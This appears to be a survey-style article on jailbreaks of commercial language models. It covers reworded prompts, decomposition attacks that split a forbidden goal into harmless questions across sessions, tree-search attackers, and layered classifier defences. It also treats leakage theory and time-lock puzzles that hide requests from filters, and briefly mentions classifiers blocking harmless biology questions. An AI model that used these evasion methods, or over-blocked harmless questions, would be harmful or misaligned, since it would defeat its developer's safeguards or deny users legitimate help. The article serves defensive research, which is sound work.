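# Jailbreaks that hide a harmful goal in harmless-looking prompts, and how commercial guardrails fare against them

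## Guardrails and the two ways of getting past them

Companies that offer large language models to the public, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, want those models to answer nearly everything but refuse a small set of requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons or breaking into computer systems. A jailbreak is an attempt to get a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. Anthropic's July 2026 draft on grading jailbreaks describes them as unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. The familiar method is to disguise a forbidden request. A user can also leave the request out altogether, ask a series of ordinary questions and combine the answers afterwards. Safeguards designed to catch disguised requests may have nothing to detect in those questions.

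The target model is the guarded model that the attacker questions. A guardrail is any safeguard on it, including the refusals its developer trained into it.

### The layers of defence

Developers stack several guardrails because each one sometimes fails. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), on the model Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) both call this "defense in depth". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, which include trained refusals, classifiers around the model, and offline detection of misuse.

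The first layer is trained refusal. After a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to decline certain requests. The model then usually refuses them, but a determined user can look for exceptions. On OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and Astra refused 91.5%, which still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers to stop.

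An input filter is a classifier, usually a smaller model, that checks a prompt before the target model answers and can block it. An output filter checks the answer. Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic combined the two in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), training both on artificial examples generated from a written "constitution" of permitted and harmful content. Their output filter checks the answer as the target model writes it, so it can cut the answer off partway.

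Each of these filters checks only the prompt or only the answer, which is sometimes too little to detect harm. An answer like "About two hours at that setting" can't be judged without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers exploited this gap, and replaces the two filters with an exchange classifier, which judges the answer together with its prompt. The first version used about 50% more compute than the two filters. To reduce this, a lighter classifier was added to screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges (about a tenth of traffic in one version) to a more accurate one. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a small calculation on the internal activations that the target model already produces while writing.

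Products differ in what they do when a classifier fires. Some refuse to answer. When a biology question to Fable 5 is blocked, the system sends it to Opus 5, a model with less biological skill, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The last layer, account monitoring, works over days or weeks. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it rates as higher risk, and its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the company trained this adjustable boundary into Astra itself. Monitoring needs stored data. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, Anthropic retains customer data for 30 days, partly to catch abuse that runs over several requests. A stateful monitor is a safeguard that records earlier queries and judges them together, and it is the only layer here with a real chance of connecting questions from different conversations.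 OpenAI has also given its monitors more context, but it describes that change in connection with high-risk users, and it has little reason to put someone who asks only ordinary questions in that group.

### One robot, three questions

Suppose, for the sake of illustration, that a developer had forbidden its model to help anyone build a robot.

In a prompt-optimisation attack, the attacker asks for something harmful, such as a robot design, and rewords the request each time the model refuses. The attacker may use a program to generate the rewordings. Every version asks for the same thing, and a successful one produces the whole design in a single answer, so the guardrails have several chances to stop it. The target model or the input filter may recognise the reworded request, and if both miss it, the output filter can still detect the design in the answer. Many failed attempts from one account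 are also a warning sign.

A second kind of attack, the decomposition attack, splits a forbidden goal into harmless-looking questions and combines the answers outside the target model, by hand or with another model. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of a robotics project split into separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The first could come from the owner of an electric bicycle, the second from someone repairing a garage door, and the third from someone with a home weather station. None of the questions or answers refers to a robot, and the questions are not rewordings of each other, so a search for similar wording would not link them.

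A filter that reads one prompt at a time could stop the second attacker only by refusing the battery question, which would mean refusing the cyclist as well. But the attack requires someone to know which parts a robot needs and how they fit together. Even when the target model answers, its answers may not provide any misuse uplift, meaning help beyond what the attacker could have managed without the model.

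Liao and colleagues took 600 harmful goals, had a model break each into five neutral-sounding questions, and put the questions to eight models. About 90% of the answers contained no refusal, 7% a partial one and 3% an outright one. The eight models ranged from a very small open model to GPT-5.2, so the figures do not describe the best-guarded products of late 2026. GPT-5.2 partially refused 19% of the questions, more than any other model in the test, but Liao and colleagues point out that a model can recognise a risk and still reveal fragments that are useful when combined.

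Decomposition can be static or adaptive. In static decomposition, the attacker chooses all the questions beforehand, so if the target model declines the one about torque, the design is missing that detail. In adaptive decomposition, the attacker chooses each question based on earlier answers. Once the battery's weight is known, for example, the next question can be about a motor that moves that weight. In tree search, the attacker also explores several lines of questioning at once, such as one for a robot on wheels and one for a robot on legs, then continues the promising ones and drops the rest.

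### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The most common measure in this literature is the attack success rate, the share of test goals for which an attack counts as successful. The rate means little without the number of attempts allowed per goal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance of getting help with chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of at least one success after fifty attempts on Astra or twelve on Neon. Real attempts are not independent, since some goals are much harder than others, but the arithmetic shows why a study that allows one attempt and a study that allows fifty can report very different rates for the same model.

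Most studies determine whether an attack succeeded with a judge model, a language model that grades the result. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a systematic review of jailbreaks that run over several turns, define success as a judge score that reaches a preset threshold. Cunningham and colleagues count a response as harmful if it satisfies at least half as many items on a checklist as an unguarded model's answer. If the unguarded answer satisfies twelve items, a response needs at least six to count. Liao and colleagues used four judge models and excluded cases in which fewer than three agreed. Li and colleagues also distinguish the judge from a monitor that a company could deploy. The judge is given the attacker's goal, whereas the monitor has to infer it from the traffic. So even if a judge recognises a finished robot design, that is no evidence that a filter would have flagged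 the question about batteries.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless traffic that a safeguard wrongly flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system silently on Anthropic's real traffic, where it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for Sharma and colleagues' system. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so these figures should be close to the false-positive rates. In a million exchanges, they amount to 500 and 3,800 flags. If ten of those exchanges were real attacks and Cunningham and colleagues' system caught them all, about 98% of its flags would still fall on innocent users.

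Companies choose how many harmless requests they are willing to block. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. When the model came out in June 2026, asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. A retrained classifier later cut such switches on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The model safety index introduced in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores refusals of harmful requests together with answers to harmless ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

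Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one. For example, suppose a detector meant to pick out robot builders scores four questions from robot builders and five from other people, which makes twenty pairs. If the robot builder's question scores higher in eighteen of them, the AUC is 0.9; guessing would give 0.5. AUC covers every possible threshold, but a deployed filter runs at only one, usually a very strict one. A detector with an AUC of 0.9 may catch few attacks if its operator allows it to flag only one harmless exchange in 2,000.

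Observation scope is how much of a user's activity a safeguard can examine together: one turn, one session, or several linked sessions. If the robot builder asks all three questions in one chat, a safeguard limited to one turn checks each question separately, while one that covers the whole session can check all three together. If each question goes into a new chat, only a safeguard that links sessions can do this. A filter can therefore fail because it classifies badly or because it never receives the evidence it needs, and a better classifier fixes only the first problem.

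### A short history

People wrote the first jailbreak prompts by hand. In 2023 researchers automated the rewording of prompts. The best-known method of that year, by Zou and colleagues, uses a program to search for text that makes the target model comply. Sharma and colleagues list it among the attacks that their output filter reduces.

Decomposition became a named threat in 2024, the date of the earliest work that Liao and colleagues cite for it. *The Trojan Knowledge* (December 2025), which brought adaptive tree search to the choice of questions, describes a 2024 system called Pandora that could already change how it split a goal as it went along. It also mentions earlier work from 2025 that used tree search but fixed its plan in advance and revised questions only after a refusal. The December 2025 paper therefore combined the two for the first time, searching over questions and using the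 answers to adjust the plan.

Defences have moved in the same direction as attacks, but later. Anthropic's paired filters date from January 2025 and its exchange classifier from January 2026. OpenAI wrote about context across conversations in September 2026, a month after Liao and colleagues published their study of attacks that spread questions over unconnected sessions.

### What kinds of evidence there are

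Most success rates come from attack studies, in which a research team tries its attack on several models with a list of forbidden goals and has a judge model grade the results. Such a study can establish that a method worked on particular versions of particular models, which the developers may since have replaced, but not that the results would have helped anyone. That requires a comparison with what the attacker could do alone, and Brown and colleagues built one kind of test for it in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025). Industry has begun to make the same distinction. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity gives the lowest grade to any jailbreak that takes the attacker no further than existing tools, and Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry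 body.

Testing a filter on a fixed collection of prompts gives its false-positive rate and AUC. Such tests take little effort to run and repeat, but their value depends on the collection. If every harmful prompt in it is obviously harmful, the test doesn't show how the filter would handle the battery question.

In red-team trials, people or programs attack a complete system with all its layers switched on. These trials come closest to real conditions. A jailbreak found in one is strong evidence of a weakness, stronger than the evidence of safety from a trial that finds none. In one trial by Cunningham and colleagues, no participant in the paid programme found a jailbreak that worked across all the target questions, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports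 what it would cost an attacker to find a jailbreak and cautions that its failure to break some models "is not a certificate of safety". Developers' own figures, such as OpenAI's 91.5%, are useful for comparing a model with its predecessor but less useful for comparing companies, because each company chooses its own tests.

Mathematical arguments can show what a filter of a given kind could never do, on stated assumptions about the attacker.

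*AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, an October 2026 article by the consultancy Convective, describes an analysis by the security research group Cisco Talos of prompt logs recovered from attackers' machines. In most of the jailbreaks, the attacker simply claimed to have permission. Because such logs record what attackers really type, they are the best guide to common practice, and they suggest that many attackers need nothing as elaborate as decomposition. But they are poor evidence of how rare decomposition is, because almost anyone reading the logs would mistake three questions about batteries, motors and sensors for ordinary use.

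## Surveys: how the attacks are classified and what tree search adds

Li and colleagues classify multi-turn jailbreaks by how the attacker spreads the goal over the conversation. How much of a log someone must read to recognise an attack depends on this. Their literature search, which ended on 10 August 2026, found 60 records, from which they kept 45 attack methods and 11 earlier surveys and benchmarks. Most of those earlier works sort attacks by the trick in the prompt or by the access the attacker needs. Li and colleagues instead distinguish four types by what the attacker plans from one turn to the next.

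### Four ways of organising an attack

In dialogue escalation, the attacker steers the conversation from topics that raise no concern towards the forbidden one, so that the request looks like a natural continuation when it comes. Someone who wanted the forbidden robot might first chat about toy cars. Each message may look ordinary, so a defender normally has to read the whole session. This type also includes attacks that split the goal into harmless-looking questions within one conversation, even if the attacker never asks for it explicitly.

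In strategy refinement, the attacker keeps the same goal but changes the approach. Some attackers follow a schedule written in advance. Others let an algorithm pick the next approach from past results, or have a language model work out why the last attempt failed. Here too, the defender usually needs to see the whole session, because a change of approach is visible only when the attempts are compared.

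In trajectory branching, an attacker runs several lines of attempts and uses the results of one to guide the others. A batch of independent prompts doesn't count. The lines can be separate sessions, or they may share an opening and diverge later. To see the pattern, the defender has to connect the lines, which can be difficult even when it has records of them all, because each may look like a normal conversation that stopped early.

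Session splitting divides a harmful goal among isolated sessions, and the attacker combines the outputs outside them. The defender must link the sessions and work out what the answers would produce when combined.

The decomposition attack therefore has no type of its own in this scheme. It counts as dialogue escalation if the robot builder asks all the questions in one chat, and as session splitting if they ask each question in a new chat.

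In the survey's full table, 33 of the 45 methods combine two or more types. Forty escalate a dialogue, 32 refine a strategy, eight branch and three split sessions. All eight branching methods also refine a strategy, which makes sense because results from several branches are useful only if they change what the attacker does next.

The table also lists the least context that would expose each method. Six methods need one turn, 28 need one session, and 11 need linked sessions or branches. If these entries are right, a filter that reads single turns lacks the context to expose 39 of the 45. But the entries are judgements that Li and colleagues made from reading the papers. They did not run detectors to check whether one session is enough for the 28, or whether a very good filter could manage with less.

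### Tree search in a number puzzle

Tree search is the usual way to automate a branching attack. It is much older than jailbreaks, and chess and Go programs have long relied on it. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) applied it to language models, using the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers with basic arithmetic.

A player starts with the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each move replaces two numbers with their sum, difference, product or quotient. There are six pairs, and each has six possible results if both orders of subtraction and division count, so the player has 36 possible first moves. These lead to 3,888 different complete games. The games form a tree. The four starting numbers are the root, and each move is a branch to a new position with one number fewer.

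Adding 10 and 13 leaves 4, 9 and 23, which cannot be combined to make 24, although the step looks like an excellent start because 23 is only one short of the target. Subtracting 9 from 13 leaves 4, 4 and 10, which can make 24, since 10 minus 4 is 6 and 4 times 6 is 24, although this step looks worse because the remaining numbers are small.

A player who always continued from the position closest to 24 would get stuck at 23. One who tried all 36 first moves before any second move would spend most of the time on positions that don't lead to 24. Every tree search has to balance going further along a promising line against trying one it has neglected. In *Tree of Thoughts*, a language model proposes moves and rates each resulting position as sure, maybe or impossible, and the program keeps the five best at each step. This saves a lot of work, but if the model misjudges the position with 4, 4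 and 10, the program discards the solution. Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the strongest Go programs of the 2010s, reduces that risk by giving extra priority to branches it has rarely visited, so it can return to a branch that looked bad at first.

In *Wider or Deeper?*, Misaki, Inoue and colleagues (2025) describe two extremes of search: going only wider, by asking a model for many fresh answers and keeping the best one, and going only deeper, by repeatedly revising a single answer. Their method uses feedback, such as a program's test results, to choose between the two at each step. On coding and machine-learning tasks, it did better than both repeated fresh answers and a standard tree search for the same amount of computation. They also note that a language model can respond to the same prompt with something new every time, so, unlike in board games, the number of branches has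 no limit and no search can try them all.

Tree search adds to plain trial and error a record of which lines of attack went well and a rule for dropping the others. Both depend on feedback. If the signal of progress is poor, the search is likely to spend its effort on attempts that look close to success but don't lead to it.

### Searching over wordings and searching over questions

For a defender, the contents of an attacker's search tree matter more than the search method. In the older systems, the branches are different wordings of one request. PAIR (2023) uses a second language model to rewrite a forbidden request based on the target model's replies. TAP (2023) does this along several branches and prunes the weak ones. *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes both as prompt refinement. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight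 Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that an attacking language model needs no access to the target's internals and writes ordinary sentences, whereas earlier optimisation methods produced unreadable strings that no normal user would send.

CKA-Agent, the system introduced in *The Trojan Knowledge*, searches over harmless-looking questions instead.

When PAIR or TAP asks the target model for a robot and the model refuses, the attacker may learn something about the guardrails but nothing about robots. Each answer CKA-Agent gets can supply part of the design and change what is worth asking next, much as each move in the Game of 24 changes what remains to be done.

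This difference exposes a weakness in Li and colleagues' scheme. They name TAP as the standard example of branching and say that a defender facing a branching attack must connect the branches. But they also say that standard branching keeps the goal whole, so each of TAP's prompts asks for the forbidden thing, and a good enough filter could catch one without seeing the others. Connecting the branches would add useful evidence that somebody is searching, but it isn't essential. A single CKA-Agent prompt gives much less evidence, so the defender probably has to see at least one line of questions together. The survey does not classify CKA-Agent, but by its definitions the system would count as branching, and also as dialogue escalation when all the questions go into one session.

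### Is prompt optimisation a family of its own?

*The Trojan Knowledge* argues that prompt-optimisation attacks form a distinct family because their prompts keep traces of the forbidden goal however much the attacker rewrites them. There is good reason to expect this, because such an attack works only if a single reply contains the forbidden content, so the target model must be able to infer from the prompt what the attacker wants. A filter that understands text equally well should in principle be able to infer it too. The paper concludes that these attacks grow weaker as developers improve their filters and refusal training. On well-guarded commercial models, it reports much lower success rates for them than for CKA-Agent, the attack it proposes. The classification therefore favours the paper's own method.

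Other surveys without that interest make a similar distinction. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, define a jailbreak as a transformation of a harmful prompt that the model would normally refuse. The attack succeeds if the answer fulfils the original prompt. PAIR and TAP fit this definition exactly. Read literally, it excludes decomposition attacks altogether, because an answer about motor torque doesn't fulfil a request to build a robot. Mia and colleagues include attacks that split up a goal, but put them in a separate class for attacks on planning and reasoning. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (2025) also lists prompt transformation and decomposition as separate groups.

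The main difficulty for the argument is that real methods don't fit into a single family. Xu and colleagues keep their seven types separate by assigning each method only to the type that matches its dominant mechanism. Li and colleagues assign every label that fits, and most methods end up with several. Zhou, Sun and Meng, in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, classify attacks by the weakness they exploit in the target model. They give even PAIR two labels, because it searches for patterns of human behaviour that the model responds to and lengthens the context as it goes. Decomposition and rewording are also easy to combine. One of CKA-Agent's predecessors split a goal into questions and reworded the ones the model refused, so it belongs to both families.

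Dialogue escalation causes a different problem. In many of these attacks, the forbidden request appears only near the end, after earlier turns have made it look reasonable. A filter that reads the last prompt can find the goal there, but the earlier turns contain no trace of it, so neither family describes the whole method.

The word "decomposition" can also mislead, because some methods that go by that name split up a request and then have the target model reassemble the pieces. The goal then reappears in the conversation, where a safeguard has another chance to detect it. *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* reports stronger suppression of both decomposition attacks and prompt transformations on models with accessible internals. This result seems to count against the argument, but reassembly by the target model may help explain it. It need not apply to an attacker who combines the answers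 elsewhere.

The argument in *The Trojan Knowledge* therefore holds for individual prompts but doesn't cleanly classify attack methods. The harmful goal may be visible in every prompt, as with PAIR and TAP; in the last prompt, as with many escalating dialogues; or in none, as when the attacker combines harmless-looking answers himself. One attack can move between these situations in a single run. A filter that checks one prompt at a time has a fair chance of catching any type of attack when the goal is visible in that prompt.

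### Organisation against repetition

Li and colleagues tested whether a long conversation weakens a model's refusals simply by being long. If it did, the attacker's planning would matter little, and a taxonomy based on planning would not explain much. They put the same forbidden questions to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3 and Llama-3.3-70B in three ways. The first was to ask directly. The second was to repeat the question after a refusal, with minor rewording, up to ten times. The third was an organised dialogue of up to ten turns that began with safe, related topics and ended with the question.

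On GPT-4o, direct requests succeeded for 12% of the questions, repeated requests for 18% and organised dialogues for 71%. The other models showed the same pattern. Repetition raised the direct success rate by two to six percentage points, while the organised dialogue beat repetition by 35 to 59 points. Length alone can't explain gaps that large, because the repeated requests and the organised dialogues had similar numbers of turns.

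The comparison is limited to four models from 2024, and developers have since strengthened their guardrails considerably. Its prompt optimisation was also crude, consisting of repetition with minor rewording rather than the guided search in PAIR or TAP, so the 18% does not estimate what those systems would have achieved. The organised dialogues ended by asking the forbidden question, which made the goal visible. The experiment therefore supports the idea that earlier turns affect how a model treats a later request, but it did not test an attacker who never makes the request. Li and colleagues left branching and session splitting out of their experiments because they found no implementations whose components they could test separately. As a result, the survey has no measurements of its own for these two types, which demand the most from a defender.

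*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to treat the size of the gap with caution. It compares five published multi-turn attacks on the same 159 harmful goals, with equal limits on turns, retries and the number of strategies. Under these limits, the ranking of the attacks changed substantially, and some lost much of their advantage. Changing the judge model also altered the ranking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that success rates partly measure how much searching the attacker was allowed to do.

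They also found that running one fixed strategy many times, with random variation, could rival more elaborate ways of generating different strategies. This is compatible with the poor results of repetition on GPT-4o, where the attacker repeated a bare request rather than an organised approach. But the finding makes the benefit of tree search harder to judge, because a search that explores many branches also makes many attempts. Unless a study gives a simpler attack the same number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the search succeeded by choosing well or by trying more often.

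## Theory: what can a filter guarantee?

Attack success rates depend on the judge model and on how many attempts the attacker gets, so no set of experiments can establish that a filter will stop the next attack. A proof might, and researchers have looked for proofs since at least 2023, but most of their results concern what filters cannot do.

*LLM Censorship* (2023), by David Glukhov and four colleagues, argues that judging an output by its meaning can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right verdict in every case. A filter can still be useful, just as virus scanners are useful even though deciding whether an arbitrary program is a virus is also undecidable. The paper also argues that a user can combine permitted outputs into a forbidden one, and that judging single outputs more accurately does not prevent this. A year later, Glukhov and a partly different group gave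 this second argument a mathematical form.

### Forcing an output or learning a fact

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, separate attackers by what they want. A security adversary wants the target model to produce a forbidden output. Each prompt has a set of forbidden outputs, and the attacker scores 1 if the model's answer is in that set and 0 otherwise. The model is secure if no prompt can score 1. Someone who keeps rewording a request for a robot design is a security adversary, and so is someone who steers a long conversation towards that request. In both cases the target model has to write the design, so an output filter can look for it.

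An inferential adversary wants to know something and doesn't care which outputs supply it. This attacker starts with some belief about the answer to a forbidden question and asks the target model k questions. Their success is measured by how much more strongly they believe a forbidden answer afterwards. None of the k answers has to be forbidden. If no prompt can make a model write a forbidden robot design, the model is secure against jailbreaks, but an inferential adversary may still learn everything they need from its answers about batteries, motors and sensors. Glukhov and colleagues therefore warn that robustness to jailbreaks "provides a false sense of safety".

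The inferential adversary's score also depends on what they knew beforehand. An experienced robot builder gains less than a novice from the same answers, and so scores lower. The definition therefore includes misuse uplift, which an attack success rate normally does not measure.

### Measuring leaked knowledge

Suppose a quiz organiser has forbidden a model to answer the question "Which of these planets has the shortest day: Mercury, Earth, Mars or Jupiter?" A contestant with no idea gives each option a probability of 0.25. The contestant asks the model whether gas giants spin faster than rocky planets, which is an ordinary question, and the reply raises their belief in Jupiter to 0.9. Glukhov and colleagues call such a gain impermissible information leakage and define it as follows:

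leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Here p_before and p_after are the probabilities the attacker assigns to the right answer before and after questioning the model. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A contestant who goes from 25% to 90% sure of Jupiter gains 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.15 nats. One who goes from 80% to 90% gains only about 0.11 nats.

Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief gives less weight to rises that end at a low probability. The logarithm alone would measure proportional change, so it would score a ninefold rise from 0.001 to 0.009 the same as one from 0.1 to 0.9, although a contestant who gives Jupiter a probability of 0.009 still has no useful idea of the answer. With the multiplication, the small rise scores about 0.02 nats and the large one about 1.98.

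When a question has several forbidden answers, the general definition adds up the same expression over all of them and leaves out the permitted answers. If the model's replies convince the contestant that the answer is Mars, nothing has leaked. Under mutual information, the standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another, that mistaken certainty would count as a gain. Glukhov and colleagues depart from this measure because a provider has no reason to worry about attackers who become confident of something harmless.

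In the researchers' experiments, decomposition set off the filters less often than PAIR did. They could calculate leakage because they used multiple-choice questions and could read the attacking model's probability for each option. A robot design has no fixed set of options, so to apply the measure to one, somebody would have to specify which of countless possible texts count as a design and how strongly the attacker believes in each.

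### A limit on leakage, and who pays for it

A provider achieves information censorship if the expected leakage over k questions is at most a chosen limit, ε, for any questions the attacker asks and any starting belief they hold from a stated collection. A mechanism that meets this limit controls how much the attacker can learn on average, unlike a filter that sorts answers into harmful and harmless.

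Glukhov and colleagues adapt randomised response, a survey method that protects people who answer sensitive questions, to show that such a mechanism can exist. Their mechanism passes on the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. To find t, the provider divides the limit ε by the largest expected leakage from any single question and caps the result at 1. If the worst question would leak 1.15 nats and ε is 0.23 nats, then t is 0.2, so one answer in five gets through and the average leakage for that question is 0.23 nats.

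A guarantee that holds only on average protects a secret weakly, because a contestant who happens to receive the answer learns all of it. The mechanism keeps no record of earlier questions, so a contestant who asks the same question five times has a 67% chance of receiving the answer at least once. Glukhov and colleagues deliberately leave out such a record because an attacker can open a new conversation for each question.

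The paper also proves a bound on the total leakage from several answers. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers together leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero when the answers are independent once the truth is fixed, but it can also account for the whole leak. For example, suppose a quiz question has two options, A and B. One reply reports the result of a coin toss, and another reports only whether the rule "A for heads, B for tails" gives the right option. Either reply alone leaves the contestant with a 0.5 chance of choosing correctly, so it leaks nothing. Together they reveal the answer, a leak of 0.69 nats. Real answers about batteries and motors are rarely this extreme, but the example shows why a provider can't protect a secret just by checking that each answer gives nothing away.

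Even in the easy case, where leakages simply add up, the limit soon becomes severe. To keep five answers within a total of 0.23 nats, the provider has to hold each to 0.046 nats, which reduces t to 0.04, so only one answer in 25 would reach the user.

Honest users suffer the same loss. If an empty reply is worth nothing to them, the mechanism reduces the model's usefulness to exactly t times what it was on every question where the provider applies it. The provider could exempt questions that have no bearing on the secret, but decomposition makes it difficult to tell which questions those are.

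Glukhov and colleagues prove a more general ceiling on what an honest user can learn, which applies to any mechanism that meets the limit. The user can learn much more than ε only by asking about something the forbidden answer doesn't already determine, or through replies that push a potential attacker towards permitted conclusions. If the forbidden robot design determines every battery fact the cyclist needs, each of those facts is also a clue to the design, so the provider can't give them out freely. The ceiling doesn't apply to a user asking about poetry, because the robot design doesn't determine the answer.

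The idea comes from data privacy. Organisations used to remove names from datasets and assume that nobody could identify the people in them, until researchers showed that combinations of the remaining details were often unique. Differential privacy replaced that assumption with a limit on what any release can reveal about one person, which organisations meet by adding noise to the data or the results. The comparison makes information censorship look somewhat better than it is. A little noise leaves an average usable, because no single person affects it much, but the cyclist needs one particular fact and can't use an empty reply.

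A provider can also reduce what each reply reveals. In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) relate the number of queries an attack needs to the information in each reply. In their experiments on seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answers, about a hundred when they also saw the model's numerical scores for possible next words, and a few dozen when they saw its full reasoning. This information is mostly about the model itself, such as whether an instruction will trigger a harmful reply. Hiding scores and reasoning therefore slows an attacker who is searching for a weakness, but an answer about batteries would still contain the same facts about batteries.

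### A filter weaker than its model

Information censorship places no limit on the provider's computing power. In practice, an input filter has to use much less computing power than the model it protects, or every request would become slow and expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this gap in computing power can make filtering impossible. The same group published a revised version in 2026 as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

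The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. A time-lock puzzle takes little work to make but a long, fixed amount of work to solve, and extra computers working in parallel don't help. A toy puzzle is to square 2 ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the solution. The puzzle's maker knows that 77 is 7 × 11 and can take a shortcut. Squaring 2 ten times gives 2 to the power of 1,024, but the maker can replace 1,024 with its remainder after dividing by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60. That remainder is 4, and 2 to the power of 4 is 16. A real puzzle uses a number so large that nobody else should be able to find its factors, and as many squarings as its maker likes.

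Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a request inside a prompt that looks innocent. Programs that generate text make random choices as they write. If those choices come from a locked request instead, the text still reads normally, and a reader without time to solve the puzzle can't tell that the choices weren't random. A model that can work out the choices from the text and has time to solve the puzzle recovers the request and follows it.

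According to the theorem, for any ordinary model and any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, somebody could build a modified model and a source of malicious prompts with three properties. First, the modified model responds to a malicious prompt almost exactly as the original would respond to the hidden request without a filter. Second, it nearly always behaves like the original on innocent prompts, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to expose it. Third, no filter that runs much faster than the modified model can tell malicious prompts from innocent ones much better than chance, and any advantage over chance shrinks as the puzzle's numbers grow. Such a filter would have an AUC close to 0.5. If it blocked 1% of innocent prompts, it would block about 1% of malicious ones.

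"Much faster" means that if the puzzle takes t steps, the filter's running time grows more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1 that the theorem doesn't specify. (This ε is unrelated to the leakage limit.) If ε were one half and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the filter would have to run in far fewer than a million steps for the theorem to apply. The theorem doesn't cover a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power, although such a filter would presumably fail too if the puzzle really allows no shortcuts. The 2026 version's conclusion that resources for safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability" may be sensible advice, but it goes further than the proof.

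The result also depends on an unproved assumption about the puzzle. A fast way of factoring large numbers would break the 1996 design. Ball and colleagues mention newer puzzles based on other mathematical problems, but in the 2025 version they leave open whether the full proof works for those puzzles.

### A specially built model

The modified model contains a routine that searches each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and carries out whatever it finds. No developer would want that routine. The theorem proves only that such a model can exist, and its proof gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces one.

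Ball and colleagues have in mind a regulator, or a customer who doesn't trust the developer, who would want an external filter that works with any model. The theorem rules out a universal filter of the kind described. They admitted in 2025 that their model may be "contrived", but replied that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts that looked like a theoretical oddity until thieves used it in 2016 to steal over 60 million dollars. The 2026 version and a follow-up study also report that some real models can decode disguised requests that lightweight filters let through. These findings make the gap in computing power a practical concern, but they don't show that deployed models meet the theorem's conditions.

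Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the result as applying to any filter-based system and any future technology. The headline's "always" is accurate if it means that no weak filter works for all models, but nobody has proved that every filtered model has a hole.

The theorem also doesn't cover filters with access to the model's internals, such as the probe in Cunningham and colleagues' final system, which reads the target model's activations. If a model had to unlock a request before obeying it, traces of the request might appear in those activations. The theorem doesn't rule out a probe detecting them, though no theorem guarantees that one would.

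An output filter has a further advantage, because a model can't deliver a robot design unless the design appears somewhere in its output. Ball and colleagues prove an impossibility result for output filters, even those with more computing power than the model, but it concerns harm that is hard to recognise. Their everyday example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. For the proof, they construct outputs that look safe and become harmful only when somebody unlocks what they contain. They acknowledge that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to see.

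Decomposition attacks don't need any of this cryptography. The puzzle gets past a filter because the filter lacks the time to interpret the evidence in the prompt. But the battery question contains no evidence of the harmful goal, so even unlimited computing power wouldn't help the filter detect it.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) examined whether something similar to the worst case happens in ordinary systems. They argue that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible, and that a filter with limited computing power can't remove all the harmful outputs that remain. They put several kinds of filter around a range of models and gradually increased the number of queries each filter could make. The rate of harmful outputs fell at first, then levelled off above zero for every model and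 filter.

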